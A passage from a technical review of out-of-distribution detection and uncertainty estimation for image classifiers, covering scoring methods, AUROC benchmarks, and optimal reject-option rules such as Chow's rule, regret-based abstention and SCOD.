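With $k=2$, ASH changes the representation (0.2, 3.0, 0.1, 2.0) to (0, $a$, 0, $a$). The final layer then computes new logits, which give a score such as the maximum logit. Finding the largest entries and running the final layer again takes little extra computation, but the engineer must also choose $k$. ASH removes weak, scattered activity that might raise a logit by chance, along with any weak feature that could have marked an input as out-of-distribution.

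**Mahalanobis distance.** LARSYS applied this distance to sensor measurements, and the modern version applies it to the representation. The engineer computes the average representation $\mu_c$ of each class and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, usually shared by all classes. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class average:

$$u(x)=\min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c).$$

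ResNet-50, a common image classifier, represents each input with 2,048 numbers, so $\Sigma$ has about four million entries. Scoring a new input also requires its distance to every class average, and ImageNet has a thousand classes. The score is still based on modeling each class as one bell-shaped cluster, and it uses no information about the directions in which outsiders differ.

**Nearest neighbours.** This score drops the assumption about the shape of the clusters. It averages the distances from the input to the $k$ stored examples $x_{(1)},\dots,x_{(k)}$ with the most similar representations:

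$$u(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_{(i)})\|.$$

The system must keep the stored examples in memory and search them for each input. For 25,000 photographs represented by a ResNet-50, it must store about 51 million numbers. Every entry of the representation counts equally, so large but irrelevant differences can hide a small, relevant one. Ordinary members of a class with few stored examples may also get high scores.

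**Ensembles.** An ensemble consists of $M$ networks, usually trained from different random starting weights. If network $m$ gives the probabilities $p^{(m)}$ and their average is $\bar p$, the variance score is

$$u(x)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{c}\bigl(p^{(m)}_j-\bar p_j\bigr)^2.$$

Another common choice is mutual information, which measures how much learning the right network would tell us about the label. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, gives the ensemble estimate as

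$$u(x)=H(\bar p)-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}H\bigl(p^{(m)}\bigr),\qquad H(p)=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j.$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, which is largest when all classes are equally probable. The entropy of the members' average prediction represents total uncertainty, the average entropy of their individual predictions represents the aleatoric part, and the difference is the epistemic part.

Suppose two networks both give the blurred cow probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5. The variance and the mutual information are both zero because the two predictions are identical, even though neither favors a class. If one network instead gives 0.99 and 0.01 and the other gives 0.01 and 0.99, the average is still 0.5 and 0.5, but the mutual information rises to 0.64 and the variance to 0.48.

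An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation to train and run as a single network. Dropout takes less, because it trains only one network and runs it several times with random parts switched off. Neither method detects errors that all the predictions share, as with the cow on the beach. Young adds that the amount of disagreement depends on how the engineer trains the networks. In a simple model of networks that fit their training data exactly, the ensemble variance is proportional to the square of the scale of the random starting weights. Doubling that scale quadruples the supposed epistemic uncertainty, even though the training data are the same.

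Maximum logit, ASH, Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours all depend on a representation trained to tell the known classes apart. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz point out that classifiers tend to discard information that is irrelevant to this task but might identify an outsider, and they see an advantage in building the score from scratch. Other researchers constrain the training so that more of this information survives. However, *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) reports that classifiers attached to a layer detected outsiders better when the examples of each class had collapsed more tightly together in that layer. According to *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), improving detection of near OOD inputs can worsen detection of far OOD inputs, and no single score performs well on all kinds.

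### How well a score separates two groups

Most studies judge a score by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of OOD inputs that the rule rejects against the share of ID inputs that it rejects, at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen ID input, with ties counting as half.

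Suppose four photographs of animals have scores of 3, 5, 6 and 9, and three photographs of tools have scores of 4, 8 and 12. There are 12 ways to pair a tool with an animal, and the tool has the higher score in 8 of them, so the AUROC is 8/12, or 0.67. The AUROC is about 0.5 for a random score and 1 for a perfect one.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling them all or taking their logarithms leaves it at 0.67, so even a perfect AUROC would not make a score usable as a probability. The AUROC also averages over every threshold, including ones that would reject half the cows. For a rule with its threshold at the 95th percentile, the share of OOD inputs that fall below that threshold is a more direct measure. This is the rule's false acceptance rate, which researchers call FPR@95.

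A score can have a high AUROC and still lead the rule to accept many OOD inputs. If ID and OOD scores both followed normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.82 would mean that a rule with its threshold at the 95th percentile of ID scores accepts 64% of OOD inputs. With an AUROC of 0.95, it would still accept 25%.

### The argument that these scores answer another question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the problem is using a classifier trained only on known classes to detect inputs outside those classes, and that a better formula can't fix this.

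1. Training rewards features that separate the known classes. A network that distinguishes cars from trucks need not develop any feature that distinguishes trucks from dogs.
2. An outsider can therefore have almost the same representation as a member of a known class. In that case no distance between representations will expose it. The logits won't either, because the final layer computes them from the representation.
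3. Even when the representation contains the distinguishing features, only some of its directions are useful. Which ones they are depends on the outsiders, so ID examples alone cannot identify them.
4. The class probabilities express doubt about which known label is right. This doubt can be high for an ordinary ID input and low for an outsider.

If these premises hold, a feature distance measures how unusual the representation is, and label uncertainty measures whether more than one known class is plausible, but neither measures whether the input comes from outside the training distribution.

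Li and colleagues tested how much information the representation lacks in four networks trained on ImageNet (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two vision transformers). For each network they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learned from the representations of both ID and OOD images, and tested it on unseen images. Training on OOD images gave the oracle an advantage over real detectors that train only on ID examples. Even so, it could not cleanly separate ID from OOD images on the hardest OOD set, which contains photographs of classes outside ImageNet's usual thousand.

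The paper calls the oracle's remaining error irreducible for any feature-based method. That claim is too strong, because a linear classifier can miss differences that a more flexible one would find. Still, given this result, a simple distance is unlikely to do much better.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues measured how much irrelevant directions harm detection. They reduced each representation to between 32 and 256 principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, and kept whichever number gave the best detection. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. However, they chose the number using OOD images, and the choice did not generalize to other kinds of OOD images. For one of the transformers, the components that helped most with unseen ImageNet classes worsened the detection of textures and wildlife photographs.

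The clearest failure comes from a small experiment on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The representations of dogs and cats overlapped almost entirely, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The photographs contain enough information to tell the two animals apart, since a network trained on both can learn to do so. But separating only three classes required few fine distinctions, and dogs are an especially hard out-of-distribution class for this network. The experiment shows that the failure can occur, but doesn't estimate how often it occurs in larger systems.

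The researchers also tested whether label uncertainty is different from being OOD. Some ImageNet photographs are ID but have high label uncertainty because they show several objects that would each justify a label. Scores based on the logits separated these photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The opposite problem occurred with OOD photographs of stripes, which the networks often gave a known label with high confidence.

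Across 14 networks and three out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution images also accepted 66.5% of OOD images on average. Larger networks did better. A threshold on the maximum logit accepted 80% of images from the unseen ImageNet classes with a ResNet-50 and 45% with the largest transformer tested, which had trained on far more data. The oracle's error for that transformer was still above 5%.

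### More data, less disagreement

Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty alone also fails to detect out-of-distribution inputs, so it doesn't help to object that label uncertainty was never meant to detect them. As the number of ID examples grows without limit, fewer and fewer parameter settings fit them, until almost no uncertainty about the parameters remains. The remaining settings then agree on every input, including screwdrivers, so a score that treats low disagreement as a sign of a familiar input will mistake screwdrivers for familiar inputs.

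They illustrated this with a network that classified airplanes, dogs and trucks and kept a probability distribution over the weights of its final layer. With more training data, the distribution narrowed and OOD detection worsened towards the level of an ordinary network with fixed weights. *JUCAL* reports a related pattern in its larger ensembles. As the training set grew, estimated epistemic uncertainty fell substantially on all six datasets, while estimated aleatoric uncertainty usually showed no such trend.

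The limit does not hold for every model. In Young's example with the hidden coin, an ideal reasoner who considers both possible values of the coin stays uncertain about the second place, however much data comes from the first. Disagreement vanishes on OOD inputs only if the model family ties their labels to those of ID inputs, as a fixed set of weights does. Epistemic uncertainty can therefore persist in principle, but in practice an ensemble may not reflect it. Young trained ensembles on a problem where the true epistemic uncertainty stayed constant, and their disagreement still fell by a factor of about a thousand.

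Rarity does not have this weakness, because a larger training set makes the estimate of $p(x)$ more accurate without making screwdrivers a larger share of the data. Li and colleagues have a different objection to rarity, which is that $p(x)$ gives only the input's density under the ID distribution. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is OOD depends on the ratio of its density under the OOD distribution to its density under the ID distribution.

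They give a one-dimensional example in which ID values follow a normal distribution with mean 0, OOD values follow one with mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Using the exact ID density as the score ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Ranking them by value, with higher values counted as more likely to be OOD, gives 0.92. The density does worse because it ranks −2 as equally likely to be OOD as 2, although OOD values are almost never near −2. But someone who doesn't know whether OOD values tend to be higher or lower than ID values has no reason to prefer the second ranking.

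### What the benchmarks show

Epistemic scores separate ID from OOD inputs on standard tests. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent comparison in *probly*, a paper introducing a software library for uncertainty methods. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, applied more than 20 methods, and averaged the results over three runs.

For ImageNet, the near-OOD sets were SSB-hard and NINCO. SSB-hard contains unseen classes chosen because they are easily confused with the known ones, and people checked each photograph in NINCO to rule out ImageNet objects. The far-OOD sets were textures and wildlife photographs. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD set was CIFAR-100, and the far-OOD sets included handwritten digits and scenes.

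| Method | ImageNet, near OOD | ImageNet, far OOD | CIFAR-10, near OOD | CIFAR-10, far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| Dropout | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| DDU | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| SNGP | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |

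The numbers are AUROCs. DDU estimates the density of the representation. SNGP constrains the network to better preserve distances between inputs and replaces its final layer with a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. The credal wrapper forms a set of plausible probability distributions from an ensemble's predictions, and its score grows with the size of that set.

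Every method in the table does far better than chance. That would be impossible if networks usually couldn't tell outsiders from known classes, as when a network that has never had to recognise dogs can't tell a dog from a cat. So what Li and colleagues assume can happen, but how often it does depends on the outsiders. A network also needs many more features to distinguish ten or a thousand known classes than to distinguish three.

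However, the table is weaker evidence for epistemic uncertainty than for detection in general. A single network has no other members to disagree with, yet its ordinary output already reaches 0.777 on near OOD for ImageNet, and the credal wrapper adds only 0.023. Temperature scaling slightly outperforms the deep ensemble there, although according to Hofman and colleagues it can capture only aleatoric uncertainty. Most of the separation therefore comes from information that has little to do with disagreement.

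The results also don't contradict the high false acceptance rates that Li and colleagues measured. Under the same assumption of normal scores, an AUROC of 0.78 corresponds to accepting about 71% of OOD inputs at the 95th percentile, close to the 66.5% they measured. The credal wrapper's 0.828 corresponds to accepting about 62%, and its 0.952 on CIFAR-10 to about 24%. An AUROC of 0.828 therefore means rejecting about 38% of OOD inputs at this threshold, not 83%.

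The averages also hide large differences between sets that share a label. The deep ensemble scored 0.849 on NINCO but only 0.717 on SSB-hard, although both count as near OOD. It scored higher on NINCO than on the textures or the wildlife photographs, which count as far OOD, so "near" and "far" are only a rough guide to how hard a set will be.

The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of method. Besides mutual information, Hofman and colleagues tested a zero-one measure, which counts only disagreement about which class is most probable. If one network gives "cow" 0.51 and another gives it 0.99, this measure is zero. Switching from mutual information to the zero-one measure, with the predictions unchanged, lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.901 to 0.799 for a deep ensemble trained on CIFAR-10, and from 0.838 to 0.608 for dropout.

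Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, had already found that mutual information was best for detecting OOD inputs, and suggested this might be because the logarithmic loss penalises overconfidence. They warn against treating mutual information as best in general, since the ranking may change with the kind of OOD input.

### Separating the two kinds of uncertainty

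A score for detecting outsiders should stay low for the blurred cow, whose uncertainty is mostly aleatoric. Evidence from 2024 suggested that the usual formulas could not do this. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) computed the aleatoric and epistemic parts of the entropy for 12 methods on ImageNet. They measured the rank correlation between the two parts, which is 1 if both put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. It was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method, so sorting the images by either part would give a similar order.

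Some correlation between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated how much by comparing the models' epistemic estimates with the disagreement among people who labelled the same images, and found a correlation of at most 0.45. This maximum is uncertain, because human disagreement is a noisy measure of aleatoric uncertainty and noise lowers correlations.

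They also found that two scores, the Mahalanobis distance and the ordinary network's uncertainty, overlapped much less, with a rank correlation of only 0.15. The Mahalanobis distance was almost unrelated to human disagreement and was the best detector in their OOD test. But that test used slightly corrupted ImageNet photographs, which are covariate-shifted and would count as ID here. The method had been trained on corruptions of the same strength, and its lead disappeared on stronger ones.

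In a reply described in *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), de Jong and others question whether correlation is the right test. They prove that valid estimates must be highly correlated on complex datasets where noisy labels and difficult inputs occur together. They propose testing instead whether the estimates are orthogonal, which roughly means that each responds to its own source of uncertainty and not to the other. High correlation is therefore weaker evidence that the estimates failed, but the proof does not show that those in the 2024 benchmark were valid.

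*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reviews work on image segmentation in which methods that separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty on simulated data did not consistently do so on real data. In that work, the supposedly epistemic part could also reflect disagreement between the people who labelled the images. The paper itself studies how the number of classes and the number of sampled predictions limit the values of the two parts.

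Wizgall and colleagues built 13 datasets from real inputs and simulated outcomes so that they could compute the true uncertainty instead of relying on indirect tests. Most of the 17 methods they compared with it followed the spread of plausible truths more closely than the full expected error, because they missed the predictor's own bias. SNGP was one of the two methods that came closest to the true uncertainty.

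In the benchmark of Hofman and colleagues, the same method detected outsiders less well than an ordinary single network on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The two studies are only loosely comparable, since Wizgall and colleagues predicted numbers from tables and Hofman and colleagues classified photographs. Still, the result fits the warning by Wizgall and colleagues that even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty might not solve OOD detection. An engineer who wants to reject screwdrivers should therefore choose a score by how well it separates likely outsiders from ordinary inputs, whatever it is called.

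## When a threshold on epistemic uncertainty is the right rule

A system may abstain because an input comes from outside the training distribution, because its prediction will probably be wrong, or because it has seen too little data to predict as well as it could. Each reason has its own best rule, and only some of those rules put a threshold on epistemic uncertainty.

### Chow's rule

Suppose that a refusal costs $\varepsilon$ whatever the input shows, and that answering $\hat y$ when the true label is $y$ costs $\ell(y,\hat y)$. The best available answer then has an expected loss of

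$$r(x)=\min_{\hat y}\sum_{y}p(y\mid x)\,\ell(y,\hat y),$$

known as the conditional risk. For each input the system pays $r(x)$ on average if it answers and $\varepsilon$ if it declines. Its choice for one photograph has no effect on the others, so taking the cheaper option every time gives the lowest total cost. It should answer if $r(x)\le\varepsilon$ and decline otherwise. This is Chow's rule. If every mistake costs 1 and a correct answer costs nothing, $r(x)$ is one minus the confidence, and the rule declines when the confidence is below $1-\varepsilon$.

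Suppose a photograph shows a cow with probability 0.7 and a camel with probability 0.3, and that a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a correct answer a loss of 0. Answering "cow" then has an expected loss of 0.3, so the system should decline if the loss for refusing is lower than that, such as 0.2, and answer if it is higher, such as 0.4. With two classes, the more probable one is wrong at most half the time, so the system should never decline when the loss for refusing is above 0.5.

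One mistake may be more serious than the other. Suppose calling a camel a cow has a loss of 5 and calling a cow a camel has a loss of 1. The expected loss is then 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 for answering "cow" and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for answering "camel". "Camel" is the better answer, although the animal is probably a cow, and the system should decline to answer if the loss from refusing is less than 0.7.

It can be hard to assign a value to $\varepsilon$, for example when a mistake harms a patient and a refusal takes an hour of a doctor's time. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, study two formulations that don't need $\varepsilon$. The first fixes the highest acceptable average loss on answered inputs and answers as many inputs as possible. The second fixes the share of inputs that the system must answer, called the coverage, and minimises the average loss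 on those. They prove that a threshold on $r(x)$ again solves both problems, and only the method of finding the threshold changes.

When inputs tie at the threshold, the system may have to choose at random which ones to answer. Suppose 60% of photographs have a conditional risk of 0.1, the other 40% have one of 0.3, and the system must answer 80% of them all. It should answer the whole first group and a random half of the second, which gives an error rate of (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3) / 0.8, or 15%, on the photographs it answers.

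The reject-or-classify rule also fixes coverage by accepting 95% of ID inputs. If the only aim were to minimize errors on those inputs, no epistemic score could beat the true conditional risk $r(x)$ at the same coverage. An epistemic score can be better only if the penalty isn't simply the error rate, if some inputs come from outside the known classes, or if $r(x)$ is hard to estimate.

### When the penalty is regret

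Predicting the toss of a fair coin has an expected loss of 0.5, so with $\varepsilon=0.3$ Chow's rule is to abstain. But no one could predict the toss any better, even with more data on past tosses, so this abstention doesn't help an engineer who wants the system to flag gaps in its training.

Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, therefore charge an answer only for its regret, the part of the loss that a predictor with full knowledge of the true probabilities would have avoided. A refusal costs a fixed amount $\delta$. The true probabilities are unknown, so they average over every parameter setting $\theta$ that remains plausible after the training data $D$, weighted by how plausible it is. If $H(x,D)$ is the model's answer and $h(x,\theta)$ is the best answer under $\theta$, the expected regret at $x$ is

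$$E(x,D)=\mathbb E_{\theta,y}\bigl[\ell(y,H(x,D))-\ell(y,h(x,\theta))\bigr].$$

They prove that the best rule answers if $E(x,D)\le\delta$ and declines otherwise. First, the ideal predictor's loss does not depend on the model's answer, so subtracting it leaves the model's best answer unchanged. Then, with that answer fixed, the remaining loss on each input is $E(x,D)$ if the system answers and $\delta$ if it declines, so the best rule again chooses the option with the smaller loss.

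Let $T$ be the expected loss of the model's answer and $A$ the expected loss of the ideal predictor's answer. Then $T=A+E$, where $T$ is the total uncertainty, $A$ is the aleatoric part and $E$ is the epistemic part. When $\theta$ is uncertain, Chow's rule compares $T$ with $\varepsilon$, and the regret rule compares $E$ with $\delta$. The table applies both rules to four coins, with $\varepsilon=0.3$, $\delta=0.1$ and a loss of 1 for a wrong answer.

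| Coin | $T$ | $A$ | $E$ | Chow's rule | Regret rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be fair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | decline | answer |
| Two heads or two tails, equally likely | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | decline | decline |
| Two heads with probability 0.8, otherwise two tails | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | answer | decline |
| Known to land heads 90% of the time | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | answer | answer |

The first two coins have the same probability of heads, 0.5, so a rule based only on that probability must treat them the same way. But after one toss of the second coin we could predict every later toss, whereas even a thousand tosses of the fair coin would not help us predict the next one.

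The condition $E\le\delta$ is the same as $T\le A+\delta$, so a threshold on epistemic uncertainty is Chow's rule with a refusal cost that rises with the noise in the input. A system has this kind of cost if it passes refused inputs to an expert who charges a fee of $\delta$, knows the true probabilities, and still makes the errors that the noise makes unavoidable. This roughly describes a warden who looks at the same blurred photograph as the network. If she can instead walk over to the animal, she removes the aleatoric doubt too, with about the same effort each time, so Chow's rule with a constant refusal cost fits better.

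With the logarithmic loss, $E$ is the mutual information between the label and the parameters, and with squared error it is the variance of the mean prediction. Franc and Paplham thus give a reason to use these two familiar ensemble scores for abstention, provided that the ensemble's members represent the plausible parameter settings well. The theorem doesn't support using the maximum logit or a nearest-neighbour distance unless they rank inputs in the same order as $E$. For linear regression with known noise, though, $E$ is itself a kind of distance, because it is a quadratic function of the input that becomes large far from the training data.

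The theorem also assumes that every input has one of the labels the model predicts. A screwdriver shown to the cow-and-camel network is neither, so there is no ideal answer from which to measure regret. Adding "none" as a third label would make regret well defined, but the engineer would have to specify in advance how plausible "none" is for each kind of input, and she can't learn that from cows and camels alone.

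Franc and Paplham tested the three possible rules on simulated data. They drew a random cubic curve, added noise whose strength varied with the input, trained on samples of different sizes, and repeated this 3,000 times. The threshold on $E$ gave the lowest regret on answered inputs at every sample size. The threshold on $T$ did almost as well with few examples, because most of the uncertainty was epistemic, but with many examples it behaved like a threshold on noise alone. The simulation met all the assumptions of the theorem, so it illustrates the result more than it tests it. Franc and Paplham leave real tasks to future work.

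### Limits on both risk and regret

An engineer may care about both quantities. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, consider a system that must answer as many inputs as possible while keeping its average loss on them below $r_{\max}$ and its average regret below $\gamma$. They prove that, under mild conditions, every optimal rule answers when

$$(1-\lambda)\,A(x)+\lambda\,E(x)\le\tau$$

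for some threshold $\tau$ and some weight $\lambda$ between ½ and 1. Here $A$ and $E$ are the true values at $x$, and no longer averages over plausible parameters.

Accepting an input adds to the risk in proportion to $A+E$ and to the regret in proportion to $E$. If the limits on risk and regret have Lagrange multipliers $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the weighted total is $\mu_1A+(\mu_1+\mu_2)E$, up to a constant. Epistemic uncertainty counts toward both limits, so its weight is at least as large as that of aleatoric uncertainty, and $\lambda$ therefore ranges from $½$ to $1$. The rule is Chow's at $\lambda=½$, where only the risk limit matters, and becomes the epistemic threshold at $\lambda=1$, where only the regret limit does.

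Suppose a blurred photograph has $A=0.4$ and $E=0$, and an unusual one has $A=0.1$ and $E=0.2$. At $\lambda=0.5$ their scores are 0.20 and 0.15, so the classifier rejects the blurred photograph first. At $\lambda=0.6$ both score 0.16, and at any higher weight the classifier rejects the unusual photograph first.

Paplhám and colleagues then asked whether methods that find regret well also do well on other tasks researchers use to judge epistemic uncertainty. Measuring regret requires the true label probabilities, which ordinary datasets lack because each image has only one label. So they used datasets in which many people labelled each image, and treated the share of people who chose each label as its true probability. The main one is CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty labels for each of the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10. They also used eight smaller image collections, on subjects such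 as plankton and tree species, and a set of faces whose ages people had guessed.

They took fourteen methods, including dropout, deep ensembles, DDU and SNGP, from Hofman and colleagues' software library. For the regret task, they ordered the test images by each method's epistemic score and measured how fast the regret on accepted images fell as the system declined more of them. They adjusted this measure so that the best possible order scored 0 and a random one scored 1, which keeps a method from ranking higher just because its predictions are more accurate. They then ranked the methods on each task and compared the rankings.

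On CIFAR-10H, the ranking for regret had a correlation of only 0.18 with the ranking for near-OOD detection and 0.04 with the ranking for far-OOD detection. Repeating the regret task with another random seed gave nearly the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.93, so unstable measurements don't explain the disagreement. The near-OOD and far-OOD rankings also agreed with each other, with a correlation of 0.92. The theory predicts some disagreement between regret and OOD detection, because the best score for detecting OOD inputs is the likelihood ratio, which is an input's OOD density divided by its ID density. This ratio doesn't depend on how well the classifier predicts labels.

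The size of the disagreement is less certain. With only fourteen methods, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.65, assuming the methods are independent. The size also depends on the loss, which was logarithmic in the figures above. With the Brier score or a count of errors, the correlation on CIFAR-10H ranged from 0.22 to 0.53, and on the faces it was 0.64 for near OOD and 0.47 for far OOD. A good result in OOD detection is therefore at most weak evidence that a method can find regret.

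The choice of loss matters because regret depends on it. In an example from Paplhám and colleagues, an image shows a cat with probability 0.9, but the model gives cat a probability of 0.55. The regret is 0.29 under the logarithmic loss and 0.245 under the Brier score. If only the number of wrong answers counts, the regret is zero, because the model still picks cat, the more likely answer.

Selective prediction is the task of declining inputs to lower the average loss on the rest. On CIFAR-10H, the methods ranked almost exactly the same on this task as on the regret task, with a correlation of 0.96. This is mostly because the true loss and the true regret put the photographs in that dataset in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.99, so a score that is good for one is good for the other. For networks trained on the full split of opinions for one of the tree collections, only 23%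 of the remaining loss was regret, and the correlation between the two rankings dropped to 0.25.

That collection and a second one, of pig photographs, were the best places to test whether separate aleatoric and epistemic estimates help, but the benefit was small. For a typical method, the best weighted sum of the two estimates came only 4% closer to the optimum than the better single estimate on one collection, and 9% closer on the other. The weighted rule is optimal for the true quantities, but current estimates are too poor for it to help much.

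Paplhám and colleagues note several limits. The regret task works only where many people have labelled each input, and the split of their opinions only approximates the true probabilities. The measured regret includes errors from a network that is too simple or badly trained, as well as errors from a lack of data. They used one network design per dataset and three to five random seeds.

### The best rule when outsiders are present

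Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, derive the best rule for a system that meets ordinary inputs and outsiders together. The engineer requires it to accept at least a share $t$ of ID inputs. Subject to that, it should minimise

$$(1-\alpha)\times(\text{average loss on accepted ID inputs})+\alpha\times(\text{share of OOD inputs accepted}),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much a false acceptance matters. Let $g(x)=p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$ be the likelihood ratio. The optimal rule accepts the inputs with the lowest values of

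$$s(x)=r(x)+\frac{\alpha\,t}{1-\alpha}\,g(x).$$

To see why, suppose the system must accept exactly a share $t$ of ID inputs. Per unit of that share, accepting inputs near $x$ adds $(1-\alpha)\,r(x)/t$ to the objective through errors on ID inputs. It also adds $\alpha\,g(x)$ through OOD inputs that look like $x$, because the share of the OOD distribution accepted there is $g(x)$ times the share of the ID distribution. Multiplying the sum of these two terms by $t/(1-\alpha)$ gives $s(x)$, so the system minimizes the objective by accepting the inputs with the lowest $s(x)$ first, until it reaches the share $t$.

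The share of OOD inputs in the test data, $\omega$, does not appear because the objective uses the fraction of OOD inputs that the system accepts, not their number. This is convenient, because $\omega$ may change from week to week.

With $\alpha=0.5$ and $t=0.95$, the constant is 0.95. Suppose the quota sets the threshold for $s$ at 0.5, and the threshold for an epistemic score based on rarity is still 7.2.

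| Image | $r(x)$ | $g(x)$ | $s(x)$ | Optimal rule | $u(x)$ | Epistemic threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp cow | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.23 | accept | 3.1 | accept |
| Blurred cow | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.64 | reject | 7.1 | accept |
| Cow painted blue | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.20 | accept | 9.0 | reject |
| Screwdriver | 0.27 | 40 | 38.27 | reject | 11.8 | reject |

The two rules disagree about the blurred cow and the blue one. The blurred cow looks familiar enough to pass the epistemic threshold, but any answer would be wrong almost half the time. The blue cow is very rare among the training photographs, but it is even rarer among outsiders and the network classifies it easily, so rejecting it would gain little.

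An epistemic threshold makes the same decisions as the optimal rule under two conditions. Accepting an outsider must matter so much more than misclassifying an ID input that the first term is negligible. With $t=0.95$, the constant rises to 8.6 at $\alpha=0.9$ and to 94 at $\alpha=0.99$. The score must also order inputs the same way as $g$. A score based on rarity does this if outsiders are equally common everywhere in the input space, as in the evenly spread outlier class of Boatas and colleagues, because $g$ then rises exactly when $p_{\text{in}}$ falls.

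Real outsiders are rarely spread so evenly. Most possible arrangements of pixels look like static, but the outsiders that a camera in a cow pasture records are more likely to be dogs, people and tractors. A rule that guards equally against everything unfamiliar rejects some ordinary images of cows to protect against inputs that never occur.

### What in-distribution data cannot teach

We can estimate $r(x)$ from ordinary training data, but $g(x)$ also depends on the OOD distribution. Franc and colleagues prove that no algorithm trained only on ID data can guarantee a nearly optimal choice from a family of abstaining classifiers for every pair of ID and OOD distributions, however many examples it gets. The result holds for any family that includes at least two different ways of choosing what to reject.

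Suppose two valleys have the same cows and camels, but the outsiders are llamas in one and tools in the other. The best rule for the first valley declines the most llama-like camels, while the best rule for the second accepts them and declines other photographs. An engineer who trains only on cows and camels gets the same data in both valleys, so she builds the same rule for both, and that rule is not the best one in at least one of them.

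This describes the worst case. Scores built from in-distribution data alone do much better than chance on standard benchmarks, because the out-of-distribution inputs there tend to lie away from the training data in the network's representation. Anyone who sets the threshold at a percentile of an epistemic score relies on that tendency.

A sample of unlabelled inputs from deployment can take the place of the assumption. The engineer might simply save what the camera records, cows and outsiders together. In the method of Franc and colleagues, called POSCOD, a second classifier learns to tell this mixture from a sample known to be ID. Suppose the two samples have the same size and a share $\omega$ of the mixture is OOD. For an input $x$, the odds that it came from the mixture are

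$$o(x)=\frac{(1-\omega)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)+\omega\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}=(1-\omega)+\omega\,g(x),$$

and solving for $g$ gives the likelihood ratio. If half the mixture is OOD, then $g=2o-1$. Odds of 10 mean a ratio of 19, and odds of 0.5 mean that outsiders never look like this input.

The share $\omega$ is unknown, but it can be estimated. Half the mixture consists of ordinary cows and camels, so even the most typical cow has at most a two-thirds chance of having come from the ID sample. An ordinary logistic classifier can give probabilities up to 1 and therefore fits such data badly. POSCOD adds one parameter that lowers the maximum probability, and $\omega$ can be calculated from the fitted maximum. This works if the OOD distribution contains no portion of ID inputs and the modified curve fits the data reasonably well. The rule will also be good only for OOD inputs like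 those in the mixture.

### Combining the two scores in practice

Before anyone had derived the optimal formula, *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) reported that better out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors could make worse abstaining classifiers. This can happen because an OOD detector should accept every in-distribution input, even those the network misclassifies, while an abstaining classifier gains by rejecting misclassified inputs as well as OOD ones.

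They measured the effect on a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes. The energy score, which combines all the logits, separated out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs from correctly classified in-distribution (ID) inputs slightly better than confidence did, with an average AUROC of 0.921 against 0.910 over nine OOD sets. But it was much worse at separating misclassified ID inputs from correctly classified ones, at 0.821 against 0.904. Their explanation is that the network learns a softmax output that approximates the label probabilities, so scores that differ from it lose information about likely mistakes.

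Their method, SIRC, keeps the confidence $\hat p$ and adjusts it with a second score $S_2$ that is lower for outsiders:

$$u_{\text{SIRC}}(x)=(1-\hat p)\bigl(1+e^{-b(S_2(x)-a)}\bigr).$$

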